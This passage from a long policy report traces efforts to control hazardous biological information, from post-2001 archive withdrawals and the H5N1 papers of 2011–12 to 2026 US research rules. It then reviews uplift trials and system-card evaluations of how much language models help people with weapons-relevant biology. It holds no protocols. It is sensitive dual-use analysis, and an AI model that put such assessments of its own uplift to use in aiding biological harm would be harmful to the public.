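More is known about withdrawals at the National Archives, which holds its own records of the weapons programme. Its staff began removing "records of concern" in November 2001, and biological and chemical weapons technology was among the subjects they searched for. The Associated Press reported that by 2007 they had withdrawn about 1.1 million pages on all subjects, including papers of an Army medical division that had studied biological weapons in the 1940s. Archivists sometimes pulled whole boxes because they lacked the time or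 expertise to read them, and officials acknowledged that many of the removed records should have been available. In 2006 FAS described a historian who asked for the 1946 to 1956 files of Fort Detrick (formerly Camp Detrick) and received 16 cartons in which withdrawal notices had replaced every file.

The Information Security Oversight Office's audit covered a separate group of at least 25,315 records, which agencies had removed from the National Archives because they believed the records still contained secrets. The auditors examined 1,353 of them and found that 64 percent contained information that clearly met the standards for classification, 24 percent clearly should not have been withdrawn, and the rest were doubtful. Few of these records concerned biology, so the figures can't be applied to the weapons reports. They do suggest that a hurried search for dangerous papers will remove many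 harmless historical records along with real secrets.

Aftergood came to accept part of the government's case. In the November 2006 Secrecy News article *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, he called the removal of the weapons reports "probably prudent". He still thought the word "cookbook" grossly exaggerated their usefulness, and he blamed Broad's article for setting off a continuing expansion of controls on unclassified information.

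### How warnings and withdrawals draw attention

Broad's first article led the government to stop selling the reports, but it also told every reader that they existed and who sold them. The withdrawal then revealed which titles worried officials, because anyone who tried to order a withdrawn report saw a message that it was not available. The Information Security Oversight Office raised the same problem in its audit, saying that a 50-year-old record may have no obvious bearing on present security until an agency creates a connection by removing it. National Archives staff had made this point to the agencies at the time, but some agencies ignored it.

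In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his enemies' warnings had drawn al-Qaeda to biological weapons. This is the best-known evidence that attention can do harm without any technical detail. The memo predates the anthrax letters and the press coverage of 2002, so neither can explain his interest. Although it is one leader's account of his own motives, and interest in such weapons is very different from the ability to make them, it is direct testimony that public warnings influenced what a terrorist group pursued.

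Officials can't simply stop giving such warnings, because legislators and the public need reasons to pay for vaccines and detectors. On the day Card signed his memorandum, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told a Senate committee that terrorist groups had "ready access" to information on chemical, biological and even nuclear weapons through the internet. He could have argued for better defences without stressing how easy the information was to find, the part of such warnings that had interested Zawahiri.

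### Copies and trained models

Officials who remove a document from one place often leave it in another. Eight of 15 withdrawn records that the National Security Archive posted online in 2006 had already appeared in the State Department's published history of American foreign policy or its microfiche supplements, according to Nextgov's *Secret program reclassifies documents* (2006). One was still readable on a public website for the series.

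AI adds a kind of copy that is harder to find. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to fit an enormous body of text. If that text includes a weapons report, the model may absorb some of the report's contents. Taking the report offline afterwards can stop the model from finding it in a web search, but it doesn't change what the model has already learned. The developer could retire the model and train another without the report, at considerable cost. But if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, the downloaded copies would remain in use. The 2003 test of whether information can be "reasonably recovered" would be as hard to meet for such a model as for a report sold over the counter.

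It is uncertain how much this matters for the reports withdrawn in 2002. A report that nobody digitised can't have entered a model's training text directly, and users may be able to retrieve little of a document that appears there only once. They are more likely to be able to retrieve passages that people have quoted, summarised and reposted, all of which a front-page story encourages. Removing a report quietly, before it has spread and before developers have collected their training text, is therefore likely to achieve more than a large recall after the news has broken.

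## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The government owned the reports it withdrew in 2002, but it has less control over new results from university laboratories, even when it paid for the research. President Reagan set the policy for federally funded research in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial development, design and production. The products of this research should "remain unrestricted" to the maximum extent possible. If national security requires control, the government must classify the research, and each agency is responsible for deciding whether to do so before it awards a grant. Nobody may restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified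 research, except as a statute provides.

The directive settled a Cold War dispute that began in the early 1980s, when the Defense Department tried to limit what foreign students and scientists could hear in American classrooms and at conferences. The presidents of five research universities protested, and a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell University then studied the matter. The panel found that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology, but that little of it came from open science. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Corson Report and NSDD 189*, the panel concluded that "security by secrecy" would weaken the country's technological capabilities. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001 and 2003.

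Researchers valued the rule because it was clear, but it has no option for a result that looks too dangerous to share with everyone and too useful to keep secret.

### Editors and advisers between the two categories

Journal editors were the first to act. In February 2003, after several published experiments on viruses had alarmed security specialists, 32 editors of leading journals issued a joint statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006). They said they would consider whether a submitted paper could be misused and reject it if necessary. The American Society for Microbiology had already begun its own review. It gave a special check to 313 of the 13,929 manuscripts it received in 2002 and sent two of these to its full publications board. It sent the board none in the first seven months of 2003.

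These figures come from the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), which also looked at how other fields handled sensitive research. Cryptographers often send their papers to the National Security Agency before publication, even when the agency has not funded them. But their leading journal published about 20 papers a year, while the microbiology society's journals alone published 6,000, and biologists were not used to working with security agencies. Major universities also barred classified research from their campuses, so if the government had classified the work, it would have lost the graduate students who do much of it. The report concluded that mandatory information controls would be difficult and expensive, "with little likely gain in genuine security". It recommended review by scientists and their institutions instead.

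In its report, the committee noted that review articles, which compile and assess published results, might guide a terrorist as effectively as a new experiment could, but it considered them beyond its scope. Most later oversight has also dealt with experiments, although language models make it easy to compile and assess published results.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed some of the report's recommendations and set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an advisory body whose voting members are experts in biology, law, security and other fields. The board defined a category of "dual-use research of concern" and proposed a system for spotting such work early. The government still had no effective system when the board received two influenza papers in the autumn of 2011.

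### Two papers reach the board

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely passes between people, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal. Whether the virus could ever spread easily among people was therefore an important question for public health. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), paid several researchers to study the question. Two teams, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the other by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, separately found ways H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between mammals. Kawaoka submitted his paper to Nature, in London, and Fouchier sent his to Science, in Washington.

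*Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Congressional Research Service, 2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. The board reviewed the manuscripts in October 2011 and decided that full publication would do more harm than good. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the work. It also urged the government to quickly set up a secure way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. HHS adopted this advice and passed it to the authors and editors.

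HHS had no authority over either journal, and it had already failed once to persuade a journal not to publish a paper that raised security concerns. This time both journals agreed to delay publication. In early 2012, leading influenza researchers, including the two teams, suspended this line of work for a year to allow time for debate, and American funding agencies observed the same moratorium.

### Why the government could not share the papers selectively

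The board's plan required research to be unclassified but open only to selected readers, a category that Directive 189 excludes. Classifying the details would have worked poorly, because the people who most needed them included foreign health officials and laboratory scientists without American clearances, and because one of the papers described work done in the Netherlands.

Export law would also have made it legally risky to show a restricted paper to many of the people meant to read it. American rules exempt fundamental research from export controls, but the results lose that exemption if the government makes prepublication review for national security a condition of funding. The researcher may then need a licence to send them abroad, or even to show them to a foreign colleague in the same American laboratory, which the law treats as a "deemed export". Violations can lead to fines and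 imprisonment. If the government had kept unclassified copies for distribution, it would also have needed an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act to refuse requests from everyone else.

Redacting the papers also posed a diplomatic problem. Countries where H5N1 circulates send virus samples to foreign laboratories under a WHO framework, in return for a share of the research's benefits. In February 2012, experts at a WHO meeting considered publishing redacted papers and sharing the rest privately, but warned of complications under this framework and national laws. Some countries might have seen secrecy as a breach of the agreement and stopped sending samples, which would have harmed the surveillance that the research was supposed to help. The experts recommended publishing both papers in full, after a campaign to explain them to the public.

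NIH then asked the authors to revise their manuscripts and the board to review them again. At the end of March 2012 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for a revised version of Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

The board attributed its change of mind to the revisions, unpublished epidemiological information and a classified briefing, but did not say how much weight it gave each. Outsiders could not check the last two, so the decision in favour of publication rested partly on secret evidence. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority on Fouchier's paper, wrote to NIH that a flawed process had produced a flawed decision. NIH disputed this. The majority may have come to think the papers less dangerous, and some members may have preferred full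 publication to an unworkable redaction scheme.

### The arguments for and against publication

Supporters of publication argued that the results could help governments decide how much to spend on H5N1 vaccines, since that depended on whether the virus could adapt to spread between people. They also argued that health agencies might use the findings to recognise a threatening strain early. Critics replied that surveillance was too patchy for this, and that watching for known warning signs might cause agencies to miss others. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to look for dangerous traits than for particular genetic changes. That weakens the case for distributing every detail, but not for telling people that the danger was real.

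Opponents feared the papers would give an adversary what the board called a "roadmap". Journals require enough information for other scientists to repeat an experiment, so a published method may let someone carry out work they could not have devised. Even with the method, repeating these experiments would have taken further knowledge and skill, which fits the evidence on tacit knowledge from past weapons programmes. But the worst outcome was a pandemic, and even a small probability of one could outweigh considerable scientific benefit. The Congressional Research Service found no accepted way to calculate the probabilities, and thought analysts could reach different but equally valid conclusions.

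Many critics worried more about an accident, in which a modified virus might escape from the laboratory that made it or from another that repeated the work. Redacting the papers could not reduce the first risk and could reduce the second only slightly. People who objected to the experiments themselves argued over the papers largely because nobody had asked their opinion before publication was being considered.

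### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government instead used export controls. European Union rules require a licence to export certain sensitive technology, including technical information about listed pathogens, but exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Dutch officials told Fouchier that he needed a licence before he could send his revised manuscript to Science. He at first said he would not apply, then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

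Erasmus challenged the licence requirement because accepting it would have let officials decide which papers Dutch virologists could submit abroad. In September 2013 a Dutch court ruled for the government and interpreted the exemption for basic research narrowly. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence, because Erasmus had already received its licence and no longer had a sufficient interest in the case.

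The licence requirement had an advantage over the American board's advice because scientists could be prosecuted for ignoring it. But it applied only to Fouchier's paper. Kawaoka sent his from Wisconsin to London under American rules that exempt fundamental research. The two governments had similar fears about similar work but asked quite different things of their scientists, so an author who wanted to avoid the stricter rule could have looked for collaborators elsewhere.

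### A toxin paper without its sequence

Redaction went more or less to plan in 2013 for a suspected new botulinum toxin. That October, the Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers on the toxin by a group that included California state health scientists. After consulting federal agencies, the authors withheld the genetic sequence until an effective antitoxin was available. Authors, editors and officials agreed, and one laboratory held the material, so they avoided much of the trouble that had defeated the H5N1 plan.

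Within two years, tests elsewhere showed that the toxin was a treatable hybrid of known types. That removed the reason for the restriction, and the sequence became public. The authors' caution was still reasonable given what they believed in 2013.

### Deciding after the knowledge exists

By the time the board first met to discuss the H5N1 papers, two laboratories had done the work, journal reviewers had read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta. The board could influence only how much detail other people would get, and when. Its intervention delayed publication by some months.

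The board also could not count on the kind of consensus that had let Camp Detrick's advisers stop a paper with a request in 1944, since the authors and editors worked in three countries. Nature commissioned its own assessment of the risks, which favoured full publication. Its editors then announced that they would not in future consider redacting key details or restricting a paper to selected readers. Even if every established journal had been willing to do so, an author could still have gone to a less careful journal or posted the work online.

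Redaction also leaves the general conclusion in print, and sometimes the conclusion is the hazardous part. After the autumn of 2011, any competent virologist knew that the experiment could succeed. Uncertainty about that is often the most discouraging part of a difficult project. Withholding the details might have slowed a virologist trying to repeat the work, but it could not restore the doubt.

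A funding agency has more options before the work begins. It can refuse the money, change the design or set conditions on how the researchers will report the results. But it must judge the research without knowing the results. NIH did not realise what the H5N1 results implied until the research teams submitted their manuscripts. This only partly excuses NIH, because it had paid the teams to find out what would make the virus more transmissible, and a reviewer could have asked what would happen if they succeeded.

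### American oversight from 2012 to 2026

The government turned to this earlier stage before the board reversed itself. A policy of 28 March 2012 required agencies to review all the life sciences research they funded for seven types of experiment on listed pathogens and toxins. NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed agents and designated ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza. If other precautions proved insufficient, an agency could classify the research, stop funding it, or ask for redaction, which Directive 189 required to be voluntary.

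A further policy in 2014 gave universities their own review duties, and that year the White House paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. A 2017 framework replaced the pause with review by an HHS panel. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, repeated a common complaint that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The small number of reviews could mean that little dangerous work was under way, or that agencies were not sending it to the panel.

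In May 2024 the Biden administration combined these rules into one policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the list of agents and experiments needing review, and complained about the burden. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the policy took effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. It also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

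The replacement was more than ten months late. The policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July supersedes the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents. Its main provisions are:

- Federal agencies may not fund research on any biological agent that seeks one of seven dangerous outcomes, or has a substantial risk of reaching one, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". Increasing transmissibility is one of the seven, so the H5N1 projects would probably be ineligible today.
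- If a project might reach such an outcome, a new independent body must review it and advise whether it falls outside the ban.
- Researchers and their institutions must certify their proposals. Violations can cost them current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life sciences money.
- Agencies may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

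The policy is much gentler on publication. It suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review of some manuscripts, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a government summary, says the policy is not intended to impede publishing. Yet the policy includes information hazards among the harmful consequences that reviewers should consider. A project's safety plan, which researchers must accept as a term of funding, may include warning journals in advance and managing how information is shared. The policy does not replace Directive 189. If an agency used such a plan to hold back unclassified results, it would face the same legal problem as in 2012, including the possible loss of the export exemption.

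The ban has divided people who want stricter oversight. The Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter control, thinks the wording is so unclear that the ban could prove either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects the ban to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects that the government had paused since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warned that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks. The tuberculosis figure gives these complaints some support, but much depends on how the review body applies the definition.

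That was still unclear in December 2026. The policy called for the review body by 18 October and for guidance to research institutions by 17 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every flagged project paused until NIH set its own requirements, and NIH had apparently not done so by early December.

These rules largely don't cover privately funded work. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must report risky research they do with other funds, but according to the policy, stopping all such work would need legislation. The policy also doesn't cover purely computational research, even when it is meant to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone seeks federal money to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. A company that trains a biological AI model with its own money,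 and releases the model or its designs without making anything, therefore needs no approval under this policy. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in computational research, including those in AI.

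## Experiments on whether AI helps people assemble the knowledge

A language model can help a person long before anyone applies for federal research money, and it can keep helping once the person is in a laboratory. Since January 2024, researchers have run trials to measure this help, called uplift.

### What a model can do with scattered knowledge

Most current language models can search the web and read sources that were not in their training text. They can help a reader with published science in several ways, and classification affects each of these ways differently.

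The simplest way AI can help is by finding the knowledge. A reader who doesn't know the technical name for a problem can describe it in ordinary words, and the model will supply the name and the relevant papers. Classification restricted access to Camp Detrick's production reports while they were secret, but it didn't restrict access to the open journals.

A model can also explain a specialist paper to a layperson or translate it into another language. Secrecy rules never prevented this, though governments benefited from how hard such papers were for beginners to follow.

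A model can combine sources, as Rosebury, Kabat and Boldt did in 1942, and classification can't stop an outsider from combining journal articles.

Scientists writing for other specialists leave out what their readers already know, and a model trained on many similar papers can often infer what is missing. Classification did give some protection here, because officials could withhold a result that the rest of the work depended on, and a model cannot reliably infer a measurement that nobody has published.

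Finally, a user can describe what went wrong, and a model can suggest why. In past weapons programmes, colleagues did this for one another. Classification kept the scientists who knew most from advising outsiders, because they risked prosecution if they did. It did not restrict the far larger number of microbiologists who never had a clearance, though they might have turned away a suspicious stranger or called the police.

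Uplift trials measure how much easier a model makes it to work with published biology. They don't show whether a model has reproduced a particular secret, which only evaluators with security clearances could check.

### The trials of January 2024

RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each published a trial in January 2024. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest divided 36 people into small teams and asked each team to plan a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had the internet and one of two language models, and the others had only the internet. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the plans written with a model still had major flaws. Participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests,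 so the trial tested the models and their safeguards together.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had some biology training. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, in a research version with weaker safeguards. Graders scored their written answers about stages of making a biological threat for accuracy and completeness, each on a ten-point scale. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those without it, while students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. None of these differences was statistically significant.

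These results were consistent with what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was saying that month about AI and the knowledge barrier, but they were weak evidence that the models were harmless. RAND compared only a few teams, and OpenAI had about 25 people in each group. Both trials graded what people wrote, and nobody tried to carry anything out. OpenAI's figures were also an early hint that experts might gain more than beginners, although with groups that small the difference could have been due to chance.

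### Novices at a computer

The next large trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much bigger effect. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long task, either with or without models. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with models could switch between several leading mid-2025 systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compare their answers.

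Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) compared with novices who had only the internet, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, accuracy more than tripled, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. Many of the questions were strict, though. They asked people to pick every true statement from a list of up to ten, and a single mistake made the answer wrong.

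One of the eight sets of questions, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in virology. Novices with only the internet scored 0.051 out of 1, novices with models scored 0.277, and expert virologists without models scored 0.222. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. On the fourth, which covered molecular biology, the experts scored 0.325 and novices with models scored 0.253. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the novices' lead on the other three sets less impressive.

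The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology questions, a model working alone scored 0.492, nearly twice as much as novices who used models. Novices who deferred to the models tended to do better than those who didn't, which suggests that some novices rejected correct answers. The main exception was a general exam of very hard questions, where novices with models beat the best model alone by 0.278 to 0.211. But a few participants had found questions from that exam posted online, so ordinary searching may partly explain the result.

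On one long virology task, models made no measurable difference: novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the key published paper. If so, the models had mainly been helping people find the right source and added little once people had it. This would matter for secrecy, because an official list of hazardous papers would then give a reader much of what a model provides. But this was only one task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

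Participants' accounts of how the models helped them differed from what the researchers found in their written responses. Nearly all participants (93.5 percent) used the models for research, and 80.5 percent took direct answers to key questions. When asked what had been most useful, 35 percent named explanations of concepts, 25 percent named finding information, and only 12 percent named catching errors. But the written responses showed many more corrections of major errors among people with models, and no significant increase in independent explanation or research. The researchers concluded that error correction might better explain the higher scores. Their estimate for corrections is very imprecise, with an interval from about 6 to 67 percentage points, but it suggests that responding to a user's mistakes may matter as much as finding sources.

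The models did less to help people recognise when their answers were wrong. When novices with models said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for novices without them. Being confidently wrong matters more in a laboratory, where it could waste weeks of work, than when someone only has to answer a question.

### Novices in a laboratory

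*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 people to use both the models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet.

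Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to learn and carry out five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction, and participants had to work out which materials to ask for. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without misuse filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

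Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three central tasks as their main measure of success. Four of the people with models (5.2 percent) and five of those without (6.6 percent) completed all three. The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would still occur about three times in four.

On four of the five tasks, more people succeeded with a model than without one. In growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with a model and 55.3 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent. That difference was significant, though it was one of several comparisons. People with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and a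 larger share of the group with models had completed each step except the final one in assembling DNA.

The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but assembling DNA required the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and they were often wrong. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but chose the right materials about as often. Between the second week and the last, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

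In a smaller laboratory trial with ten novices, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) also found that people with access to AI models did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Why an insignificant result doesn't show that AI has no effect

Too few people finished the central tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial to show that AI made no difference, though people often summarise it that way. If two more people with models had finished, their group's success rate would have been 7.8 percent, higher than that of the group without models.

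The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of people without models and 40.4 percent of people with them would finish, in which case about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect the difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 percent and 27 percent for the two groups. At the rate the internet-only group achieved, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

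To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which also allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. It estimated that a person with a language model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a person without one, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. To see what this means, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 novices would succeed at some task with only the internet:

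- The central estimate is that 142 out of 1,000 would succeed with a model as well.
- At the bottom of the interval, 74 would succeed, so the model would have made people worse at the task.
- At the top, 262 would succeed, which is a large increase.

Because the interval includes 1, the result isn't significant by the usual standard, and the data are as compatible with no effect as with a doubling of the success rate. The calculation gives an 85.5 percent probability that the effect is positive. The models probably helped a little, might have helped a good deal, and probably didn't triple the success rate.

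The estimate of 1.42 also warrants some caution, because the researchers devised the analysis after seeing how few people finished, and it combines quite different tasks. Participants could also choose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks opened only after they had completed others. The upper limit of 2.62 is more useful to policymakers than the central figure because it indicates how large the effect could plausibly have been. But it applies only to beginners who used mid-2025 models for eight weeks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

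### Experts and the models of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested people with much more training. In its trial for Claude Mythos Preview, published in 2026, 33 biologists with doctorates worked on a written virology task. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. This time the difference was statistically significant. In an earlier trial, experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high as experts with only the internet.

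Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete and correct plan. Plans by people using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is older than Opus 4.6, so its better result is a sign of how noisy such small trials are. A plan with four critical failures would not work as written, but an expert might fix some of them in the lab, and this kind of trial can't measure how many.

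Not every test with trained biologists has favoured the models. In 2025 Kevin Esvelt asked biologists to predict the consequences of a technology they didn't know well. Those with access to AI models did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models gave them false information, although the difference wasn't significant.

In the autumn of 2026 companies published further results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 assesses the model against two thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1 but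 treats it as if it does, and concluded that it does not cross CB-2. For an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic had called the CB-2 decision much less clear than before, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The company based its CB-2 decision partly on experts' opinions. Biologists who used Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4, the score for insights that few experts in the world could offer. Of the three chemists quoted in the card, two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it 0.

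In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that a model can make up for much of a biologist's lack of specialist knowledge, at least in written work, but the evidence is weak because there were only five teams and none worked without a model.

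In November 2026, Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with a model in two versions. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. According to the system card, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in an exercise on rare-earth metals. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

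These figures come from graders' estimates and participants' impressions, which can be wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the participants without models became steadily more convinced that a model would have helped. Mowshowitz agrees that the new model doesn't cross CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that this method will give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

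The card describes Mythos 5.2 as highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of what is new or important. It sometimes cites papers that are only superficially relevant and treats minor variations on existing work as more original than they are. Experts similarly found its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, a very reliable partner for reviewing the literature, but it also gave overoptimistic plans and quantities that turned out to be guesses. It readily revised the plans when users challenged it, but users who didn't know what to challenge carried its errors forward. In terms of the old argument over compilations, the models now do most of the labour but users still supply a good part of the judgement, which may explain why experts seem to gain so much.

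OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating doesn't prove that either model would help someone cause biological harm. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in 2025, it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it activated the safeguards for that rating as a precaution.

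The card also includes tests of abilities that the earlier trials barely touched. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model had to predict whether an experiment would support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model couldn't have found the answers by searching. This tests inference more directly than any set of questions about published science. A model that did well on it would weaken the protection that secrecy gives to unpublished experiments, because someone could use it to choose which experiments were worth trying. Another test measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out by itself.

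### What benchmarks add

Companies and outside testers also use benchmarks, which are sets of questions that models answer without human participants. Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, so testers can keep up with new models better than they can with trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model had already outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test before their study. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an updated version, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Novices using mid-2025 models scored about half as high as Mythos 5.1 on the earlier version.

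SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that helped develop the virology test, checks some models before their release. In April 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its knowledge tests, but results on longer tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, found that model highly capable, with some scores up and others down, and no distinct jump in biology. On a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory methods, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, another 2026 model, scored 43.8 percent, below the experts' 54 percent.

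Benchmarks are good evidence of what a model can answer but poor evidence of what a beginner can do with the answers. Specialists write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter, while a beginner may not know which details to mention. The laboratory trial shows how wide the gap between benchmark scores and beginners' results can be, because its organisers chose their models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

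The virology test also can't show whether the danger is growing once every new model scores far above the expert average. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and Anthropic doesn't consider differences of this size meaningful.

### Does tacit knowledge still protect?

The history of weapons programmes suggested that practical skill, passed on between people who worked together, was a larger obstacle than missing documents. In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued that this tacit knowledge protects less than people suppose, because much of what specialists call tacit can be put into words and a determined person can learn it from written guidance. If they are right, companies that counted on tacit knowledge when they judged their models safe have underestimated the risk.

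The laboratory trial is the best evidence on both sides of this argument. Growing human cells requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that people are thought to learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed, and they say the result challenges the assumption that such skills need direct mentorship. The result supports Brent and McKelvey, but AI explains little of the novices' success, because online video had apparently lowered this barrier already.

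Sceptics can reply that about 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the central tasks, with or without a model. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, and they did not have to find a supplier, set up equipment or join the stages into one project. A real weapons effort would involve all of that, and large programmes with professional staff have failed at it. The trial also doesn't address Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main evidence, which concerned how organisations learn, because participants worked separately on prepared tasks.

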